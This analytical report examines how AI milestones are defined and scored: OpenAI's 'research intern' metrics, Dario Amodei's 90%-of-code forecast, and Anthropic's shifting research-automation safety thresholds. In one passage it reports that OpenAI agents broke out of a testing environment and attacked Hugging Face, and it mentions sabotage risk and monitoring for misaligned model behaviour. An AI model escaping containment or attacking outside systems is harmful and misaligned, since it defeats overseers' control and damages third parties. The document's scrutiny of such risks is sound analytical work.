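Pachocki's spring account is harder to reconcile with the September definition. If the intern and the researcher differ in how long they work mostly autonomously, the intern must work that way for at least a while. "Under human direction" doesn't require that, since it covers both a person who hands over a task on Monday and collects the result on Wednesday and a person who corrects the system every ten minutes.

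The two accounts also measure time differently. Pachocki was talking about how long the AI works, while the "few days" in the September definition are how long a skilled person would need. If an agent finished a task in forty minutes that would take a person three days, that would not show it could work alone for days.

The ordinary meaning of "intern" supports OpenAI on some points. Companies usually give interns a well-defined project and a supervisor, and don't expect them to choose the research programme. But managers also expect a summer intern to finish a reasonable share of the work and to need less help in August than in June, and the definition requires neither.

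So OpenAI mostly defined the term for the first time in September, and its definition required less autonomy than Pachocki had suggested in the spring. OpenAI already knew what its agents could do when it chose the definition. No public evidence shows that it fitted the wording to the results, but it could have.

### What would satisfy the September definition

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) identifies the three qualifications that most limit OpenAI's claim: the tasks are well-defined, a person steers the system, and the work spans a few days rather than a few months.

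"Well-defined" excludes much of what makes research difficult. "Train this model at three different learning rates and report which gives the lowest error" is a well-defined task. A researcher might need a week to turn "Find out why our models get worse in long conversations" into a list of tasks like that, and the definition doesn't count that week. If a researcher spends two days specifying a task that would take three days to do, an agent that does it perfectly saves only one day.

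The definition is weakest in its use of "including," which, read literally, requires only that some of the tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that spent nearly all its time on ten-minute jobs and occasionally completed a longer one would qualify. OpenAI presumably meant something more demanding, but it did not say how many longer tasks the system had to complete or how varied they had to be.

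The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, which determines whether such a system is useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three days, and checking an agent's attempt takes half a day. If the agent succeeds one time in four, the researcher spends an average of two days checking per success and saves a day. An agent that succeeds one time in ten also "can carry out" the task, but the researcher would spend an average of five days checking per success to avoid three days of work.

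### The evidence in September

OpenAI said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", and published many of them. Most track how much its staff use agents, which is easier to measure than how well the agents do research.

The most widely quoted figure was that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this is almost 25 agent-hours per human workday. OpenAI would get roughly the same figure if every researcher kept one agent running day and night, or four agents running for about six hours each.

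The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misreads OpenAI's figure as meaning that agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each human day. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours chasing the wrong bug adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or better models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

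Agent use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these values from the prices it charges outside customers, not from its own costs. It also counted everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues about the company's coding agent, Codex.

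There was some evidence that this use affected research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI noted that the increase coincided with the adoption of Codex, but also that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would let researchers run more experiments even without agents. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels for technical help, and the questions apparently didn't move to another channel run by people. These are small pieces of evidence but fairly persuasive, because researchers with a broken experiment have little reason to ask an agent if it doesn't help.

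OpenAI also sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's published taxonomy of research tasks, which has six groups: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments as they ran. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

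That last result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But OpenAI measured the volume of text, and planning doesn't take much text. The decision to run an experiment may fit in one line even if the experiment needs thousands of lines of code. An agent could influence many decisions and barely show up in this measure, so the low figure is weak evidence that people do the planning, although nothing else OpenAI published contradicts that claim.

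The most relevant evidence was how often agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for each. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Those tasks probably included a lot of the harder research, because it is much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether somebody has correctly explained a puzzling experiment.

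OpenAI also reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Agents therefore finished fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length without help, whatever the overall success rate.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from these tasks, which would take a person at most one working day, but its definition of the intern mentions tasks of a few days. OpenAI's written account gives no success or intervention rate for tasks that long.

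OpenAI was fairly open about other limits. It called the measurements preliminary and expected overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest, because research has many bottlenecks.

### The November update

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November 2026. It includes the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention, which is a more useful measure than anything in the September post. The October figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

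| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent running time for each human workday, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Daily use by the median researcher, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | More than $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

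Agents' success without help doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and almost tripled for the longer ones. OpenAI warned that better models might not be the only reason, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. They may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or come to trust agents with harder work, which would hide some of it. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, since two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

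The value of agent use also needs careful interpretation. It roughly quadrupled for the median researcher in about two months, while average running time nearly doubled. This is probably partly because researchers moved to more expensive models, which OpenAI listed as a possible cause.

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The summary of *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as agents failing 75 percent of such tasks, but they may have completed some of that 75 percent after a person stepped in.

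In interviews for the report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, agents had begun to contribute to research beyond the September definition. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

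In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a commentary on LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) noticed that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, even though researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July. A shortage of computing power could explain this, since an agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes but the experiment still needs chips to run. Researchers might also have been running better experiments rather than more of them. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

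### Three meanings of "intern", one set of figures

Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on what a research intern has to do, and three reasonable readings of the term lead to very different verdicts from the same figures.

If an intern is a system that does some few-day research tasks with help, which is close to the literal September definition, OpenAI has almost certainly built one. By October, agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without any help, so it would be strange if they never completed a three-day task with a researcher correcting them along the way. This conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's word, because the reported success rates stop at eight hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users asking for at least one task of more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026, but that shows only what people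 asked for.

If an intern has to finish most few-day tasks alone, OpenAI had not met the goal. The intervention figure in its September post shows that agents were finishing fewer than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unassisted, and in October the share was 35 percent. Tasks of a few days are presumably harder still, since agents did worse on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. Researchers may have been giving agents unusually difficult work, and the rate on ordinary intern projects may be higher, but OpenAI published nothing that shows this. Agents did finish most of the monitoring tasks alone, so they may already have been this independent in one part of the job.

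On the third reading, the system has to be good enough to replace a human intern. The published data can't show whether it is, mainly because they include no human interns. Agents succeeded on 35 percent of tasks without help, but human interns ask a lot of questions too, and nobody knows how many of the same tasks they would finish without asking one. The interviews include complaints about the agents' research judgement, but human interns' judgement is often poor too, so the complaints don't show that agents are worse.

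In a fair test, interns and agents would work on the same projects, judges would grade the results without knowing who produced them, and the testers would count the hours supervisors spent helping each. The test would have to run for months, because part of an intern's value comes from learning how the team works. Many companies also hire interns hoping that some will become good researchers, and an agent that did every assigned task would not serve that purpose.

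OpenAI's survey of 101 people offers some indirect evidence. The median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That suggests the agents are worth more than a few interns to the people who use them. But respondents didn't actually have to give up any colleagues, and the agents would still need the remaining 60 percent of the team to direct them. Respondents were also valuing several agents per person, since more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

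Cost also complicates the comparison. At $2,400 a day, 20 working days of agent use by the median researcher would cost an outside customer $48,000, far more than most interns earn in a month. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, and the agents do much more work than one person, at least by volume. These figures show that OpenAI found agents useful enough to use heavily, but not what would happen if a team replaced an intern with an agent.

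### Has the 2028 goal changed too?

The goal for March 2028, an automated researcher, is much more ambitious, and its wording has also changed. In October 2025 OpenAI described a "true" and "legitimate" researcher that could deliver larger projects autonomously. In September 2026 it wrote that it aimed to build one that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning (the technique behind modern AI) and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend).

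"Can work under human supervision" might mean that the system works independently but lets people oversee it, or that it can work only when people oversee it. A system that needed a researcher to get it unstuck every day could meet the September description but not the October one, which required it to deliver projects autonomously. The new goal is easier in that respect, but it adds a safety requirement, because an AI researcher that hid its work from its supervisors would no longer qualify, however brilliant it was.

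OpenAI had good reasons to add that requirement. Its agents had recently broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some training in response. In September it admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. Pachocki published an essay the same day, "An Alien Mind", arguing that the main challenge was to automate AI research while keeping people involved in it, as Kahn reported. Someone with that view would want the goal to include supervision even if the system didn't need help.

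The autonomy requirement may therefore still apply, though OpenAI does not state it. Kahn described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, which is a reasonable interpretation but does not appear in OpenAI's post. Choosing the questions is a large part of the difference between a researcher and a very good assistant. It also matters for safety, because a person who chooses the questions can refuse to pursue a dangerous one.

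OpenAI has made the subject of the research clearer. "AI researcher" can mean an AI that does research of any kind or a system that does research on AI. The Decoder's account of the livestream mentioned human scientific research in general, while The Information understood Pachocki to be predicting systems that do AI research. The September post specifies AI research, so a system that made discoveries only in biology would not count.

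OpenAI hasn't made the rest as clear. Altman's livestream remark about having the researcher by March 2028 and defining "what that means" could be a promise to publish a definition before the deadline, or an admission that the definition would come with the system, as the intern's did. A useful definition would state how large the projects are, how many the system must finish, how much help it may have and who picks the questions. OpenAI could decide these things before it knows how to build the system.

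Meanwhile OpenAI was talking more about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Willison (2026) joked on 6 September that it was "their new AGI", and observed that the research post didn't even spell out the abbreviation. As a term, RSI has the advantage over AGI that people can measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. But like AGI, it has no obvious endpoint, since AI helps to build better AI whether it saves researchers an hour a week or runs the whole laboratory.

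### Did OpenAI mark its own work?

Gear Live correctly objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result. OpenAI also stood to benefit from the result, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could point to a research goal met on time. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the announcement came a day after the company had acknowledged another case of its AI misbehaving, so OpenAI probably welcomed some good news.

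OpenAI's defenders can answer that it had no duty to publish any of these figures. If it had only wanted favourable headlines, it could have announced the intern without disclosing that people had intervened in most of the successful longer tasks, and it would have had no reason to publish the 25 percent result for inference code two months later. OpenAI presented the September post as an attempt to set a norm of public disclosure, and said that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Grendel1209, who thought the November data weakened the case for a large speed-up in AI research, still praised OpenAI for releasing them in such detail.

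The defence is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI hides weak results, because the company published figures that critics can use to show that the agents were not very independent. Corporate announcements don't usually include such figures. But the defence doesn't answer the complaint about the definition. OpenAI has not said what would count as a pass, so nobody can tell whether its figures amount to one, however many it releases.

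Outsiders also can't repeat the measurements. They don't have the records of what researchers asked for, so they can't check the classifier's judgements, its estimates of how long a person would need, or the tasks OpenAI excluded. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. The change may well have improved the method, but it makes the September and November success rates difficult to compare. OpenAI said it would keep tracking signs of RSI but gave no date for its next update, according to EconoTimes.

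## Predictions that AI would write nearly all code, and how they were scored

OpenAI didn't define its research intern until the month the goal was due. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code had a number and a deadline from the start, which should have made it much easier to score, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Whether the forecast came true depends heavily on both.

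### What Amodei said in March 2025

Amodei made the forecast in answer to a question about jobs. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, had asked whether AI would let people do many more things or leave everyone on the sofa living on a basic income, according to the council's transcript. Amodei expected a mix of the two and gave programming as an example. He said of a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," and added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

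He immediately added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, choose its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive while they still had to do those tasks, but he thought it would eventually take over "all those little islands" as well, in every industry.

Amodei did not limit "the code" to Anthropic in his answer. Froman had asked about employment in general, so listeners could reasonably think Amodei meant most professional programming. The best argument for a narrower reading is weak. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which may refer to Anthropic's own experience.

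Other executives made safer predictions. Mark Zuckerberg said in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within about a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Kevin Scott of Microsoft predicted that AI would write 95 percent of all code within five years.

### What he said after the deadline

The six-month forecast period ended on 10 September 2025. That month Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". This claim covered only Anthropic's code, and its range included figures below the 90 percent he had forecast. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers.

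In October, Amodei discussed the forecast with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Amodei said it was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly", though most of the headlines used his first answer.

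Amodei gave a third version to Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled predicting that AI would write 90 percent of the "lines of code", though he had not mentioned lines in the original prediction. He said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, and also called it "a very weak criterion".

The forecast had therefore narrowed from code in general, to code at Anthropic and some customers, to code on many teams there. Amodei gave these explanations after the deadline, and each made the forecast easier to meet, though a forecaster can reasonably explain what an offhand remark meant.

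### One week's work, four percentages

A "share of code" can mean several things. A company might count all the text its models produce, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It might count the AI-suggested lines that engineers accept, or only those they merge into the shared codebase that the company's products run on. It might also count whole changes merged without a person editing them.

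Suppose an engineer's AI agent writes 10,000 lines of code in one week. The engineer accepts 4,000 of them and throws away the rest. Of the accepted lines, 2,400 belong to scripts that the engineer runs once and deletes, and the engineer merges the other 1,600 into the shared codebase. The engineer also types 400 lines by hand and merges them all. The 2,000 merged lines arrive as ten separate changes, and the engineer wrote or edited part of six of them.

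| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All lines produced | 10,000 of 10,400 | 96% |
| Lines accepted, including one-off scripts | 4,000 of 4,400 | 91% |
| Lines merged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 80% |
| Changes merged without human edits | 4 of 10 | 40% |

All four figures are correct. The first is the least informative, because an agent that repeatedly fails and starts again raises it. The last is closest to what people picture when they hear that AI writes the code, but companies rarely publish it.

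AI's share of the code can also be much higher on some teams than across the whole company. If AI wrote 90 percent of the code on teams that produced a third of a company's code, and an average of 30 percent on the other teams, it would have written 50 percent of the company's code. The chief executive could still truthfully say that AI was writing 90 percent of the code on many teams.

### Independent scores

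In October 2025, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published the most careful attempt to score the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood applied the forecast only to Anthropic, a reading it considered charitable, and counted mainly merged code. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI was writing around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams but only about 50 percent across the company. If every useful line counted, including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

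Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had failed, but was bothered less by the miss than by Amodei calling the forecast "absolutely true" without clearly taking that back. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months and roughly a 65 percent chance of being right within six, so forecasts like that should fail about a third of the time. Redwood also noted in his defense that people often quote the twelve-month forecast without its "may".

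Other scorers applied the forecast to all code. The Information asked Claude, which gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the estimate would have to be off by a factor of two for the forecast to be right. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI startup Julius AI, told the publication he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of frontend code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. Its scorecard sorts settled forecasts into hits and misses, so it doesn't distinguish forecasts that came true late from those that never did.

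### The figures in 2026

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said AI had written 100 percent of his code for more than two months. He thought the figure for the whole of Anthropic was close to 100 percent. Nolan (2026) reported both claims in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*.

Anthropic's own measurement four months later was lower. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90 percent or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. The Decoder headlined its story on the report *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, while The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic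 says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and because some of the remaining lines come from other software. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, people wrote 10 and other software generated 8, Claude's share would be 82 percent of all lines but 89 percent of those written by Claude or a person.

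Figures from other companies are lower. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) reports Microsoft's figure from May 2025. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers Google's figures and a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) covers a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

| Whose code | When | AI's share | What it counts |
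|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 2025 | 20–30% | The company's code |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic | By June 2026 | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, with scripts and experiments |
| Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted" |
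| JetBrains' respondents | 2026 | 47% | New code |

On 27 October 2026 the French technology site LeMagIT covered the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). That share had risen by up to ten percentage points since May if it counts merged lines, but may hardly have changed if it includes scripts.

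### Wrong, right in places, or late?

Amodei's prediction was wrong as a forecast about all code. Nobody has measured AI's share across the whole industry, but survey estimates were below half even in 2026. At Google, which has strong reasons to use AI heavily, the share was 75 percent seven months after the deadline.

The forecast came true on time for some teams at Anthropic, and probably for some of its customers. But a forecast that AI will write 90 percent of the code "at least at some places" would have been nearly impossible to get wrong, because that was already true in some places when Amodei spoke. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of the startups in its winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

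For Anthropic as a whole, the fairest verdict is that the forecast was late. AI wrote roughly half of the company's merged code a month after the deadline and more than 80 percent eight months after it. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. That guess looks about right or slightly early. Amodei was off by several months on a large change, but that is still a better record than most people had in 2025, when many engineers thought the forecast was absurd.

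The twelve-month forecast is harder to score because it was hedged with "may". By March 2026, AI was writing essentially all of the code for some engineers, including Cherny, but not for Anthropic as a whole, judging by the company's figure for May, and certainly not for the industry.

### A share of code is not a share of work

Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, system design, code review and debugging. If AI cuts coding time by 90 percent and the other tasks take as long as before, the same work takes 64 percent of the week. The engineer's output therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

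Even if AI removed all of the coding time, the engineer would be only 1/0.60, or about 1.67, times as productive. If checking the AI's code took an extra tenth of the week, the factor in the 90 percent case would fall to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To become ten times as productive, the engineer would have to finish a five-day week's work in half a day, which is impossible while three of those days go to work other than coding.

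This helps settle a disagreement in the comments on Redwood's post. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 percent of the code, while one reader expected at least a fourfold gain unless code quality had collapsed. But the gain can stay below twofold even with good code if coding is less than half of an engineer's job.

The example could overstate the time AI saves because it treats 90 percent of the code as 90 percent of the coding time. AI may write the easy lines and leave the hard ones, which take longest. The example could also understate the savings because it leaves out agents' help with testing, debugging and design. Amodei may have included that help when he said in October 2025 that teams were about ten times as productive, but it would have to account for a very large part of the gain.

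Anthropic's measurements also show the amount of code growing faster than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Code review had become a bottleneck. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group, using a broader measure, found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before.

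The same bottleneck shows up at ordinary companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which helps separate the tools' effects from general trends. Engineers became more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry over into more finished software. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

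### Writing code and replacing engineers

Amodei told Patel that people had misunderstood him as saying companies would no longer need 90 percent of their software engineers. He has a good case, because in his original answer he distinguished writing code from doing an engineer's job by listing what programmers would still have to do. People who quoted only the percentage left that out. But he was answering a question about jobs and went on to predict that AI would eventually do everything, so some listeners understandably heard a forecast of mass layoffs.

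He added more detail later. In October 2025 he said that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more. To Patel he described a series of steps:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the code.
2. AI writes all of it.
3. AI does 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
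4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

Amodei said the difference in productivity between the first two steps was big. In the example above, productivity rises only about 7 percent, from 1.56 to 1.67. He could still be right if engineers who never write or edit the code themselves can run many agents at once, which the example doesn't account for.

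Patel objected that compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into code a machine can run, already write all the lines in one sense, yet nobody concludes that they do all the work. Amodei agreed. He expected the fifth step to happen eventually but gave no date for it. He predicted that AI would be able to handle coding from end to end within one or two years, so by early 2028 at the latest. This time he has listed some of the tasks, but he hasn't said how often the AI would have to succeed at them.

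## Research-automation thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic faced only some mockery when Amodei's forecast about code came true late. AI companies use similar definitions in their safety policies, where more depends on them. Each policy names capability thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the company must take steps such as tightening security, publishing an argument that the model is safe or, in some cases, halting development. The thresholds for automated AI research are among the most important, because a company whose AI improves its own successors might advance faster than anyone can check the results.

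These duties give a company a reason to prefer a harder definition of an automated researcher, since meeting the definition would require it to spend money or slow down, whereas a company that has promised to build one benefits from an easier definition. Making the threshold harder to reach therefore weakens a safety policy, even though the same change would strengthen a promise.

### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

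In October 2024, Anthropic set a threshold that a model would reach by either fully automating an entry-level remote researcher's work or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the combined growth from more computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic would then need at least its ASL-3 security standard, designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It also expected to need protection against governments and a strong case about the risk of the model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards, so it would have had to stop if they were not ready.

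In March 2025 Anthropic split the two tests into separate thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists them as AI R&D-4 (the entry-level researcher) and AI R&D-5 (dramatic acceleration). The split made the requirements clearer but slightly less strict. R&D-4 now required only ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals, while the stronger ASL-4 standard, meant to keep out state-level attackers, applied only to R&D-5.

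Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers Anthropic had to stop under ASL-3. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at this level did not depend much on employees stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard.

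### How Anthropic ruled the threshold out

At first, Anthropic could assume that a model was unable to replace a researcher if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut works only while models fail at these easier tasks. By spring 2026, Anthropic was reporting that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours.

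Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, including the harder ones. Anthropic then relied heavily on asking its staff. Heavy users of the model reported that it multiplied their output, by a median of about two and a mean of more than three, but none thought it could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. The two answers are compatible, because a tool can make an experienced person much faster and still be unable to do a job alone. But the second answer is the opinion of people who work for the company that would have to provide the safeguards if the model could do that job.

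On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed R&D-4 either, but said that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this uncertainty, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

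METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and that Anthropic had not published much of this evidence. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

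### The 2026 rewriting

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold referred to the work of large, top-tier research teams instead of the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic revised this threshold twice more by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the later wording and the reasons for the changes.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
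|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, as separate thresholds with separate duties |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Automating or dramatically accelerating top-tier teams, including fitting "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, with the doubling applied to AI capabilities overall and not to researchers' productivity |
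| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or an observed or expected doubling of progress that seems likely to lead to still faster progress |

Anthropic called the April change a clarification because readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either kind of doubling. The company wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, though the changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

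The two meanings differ greatly in practice. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

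Researchers would need to become far more than three times as productive to triple the pace of discovery. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that they also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not supply more chips. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the required increase in labour is about four to nine times, and thinks it rises to perhaps ten as the easy discoveries run out.

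By contrast, the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll was already a fourfold gain in output. The true gain was less than twofold only if that answer overstated it by more than a factor of two. If in April Anthropic had based its threshold on productivity, it would probably have crossed it already.

The July revision excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved a company's progress but AI tools doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged. AI would be responsible for half of the company's progress, but this would not count under the July wording. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace might well stay steady. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

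### What the threshold now requires

The rewrite changed the threshold's consequences at least as much as its definition. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It therefore separated the measures it planned to take alone from more demanding ones it recommended to the whole industry, of which it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

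Anthropic's own plans at the research threshold are still substantial:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic checks of how Claude behaves, including examination of the model's internal workings
- internal testers who are better at getting around the safeguards than everyone in its established bug-bounty programmes combined
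- published risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Security against the best-resourced governments, which R&D-5 would have required, is now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong case for safety and it has not yet matched them. Neither case applies when several companies are close together and not all of them are careful, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

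*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day of the rewrite, predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". It defended the change partly by noting that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Both points are true, but a promise that a company can withdraw with an explanation is still stronger than a recommendation it has said it may not follow.

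### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

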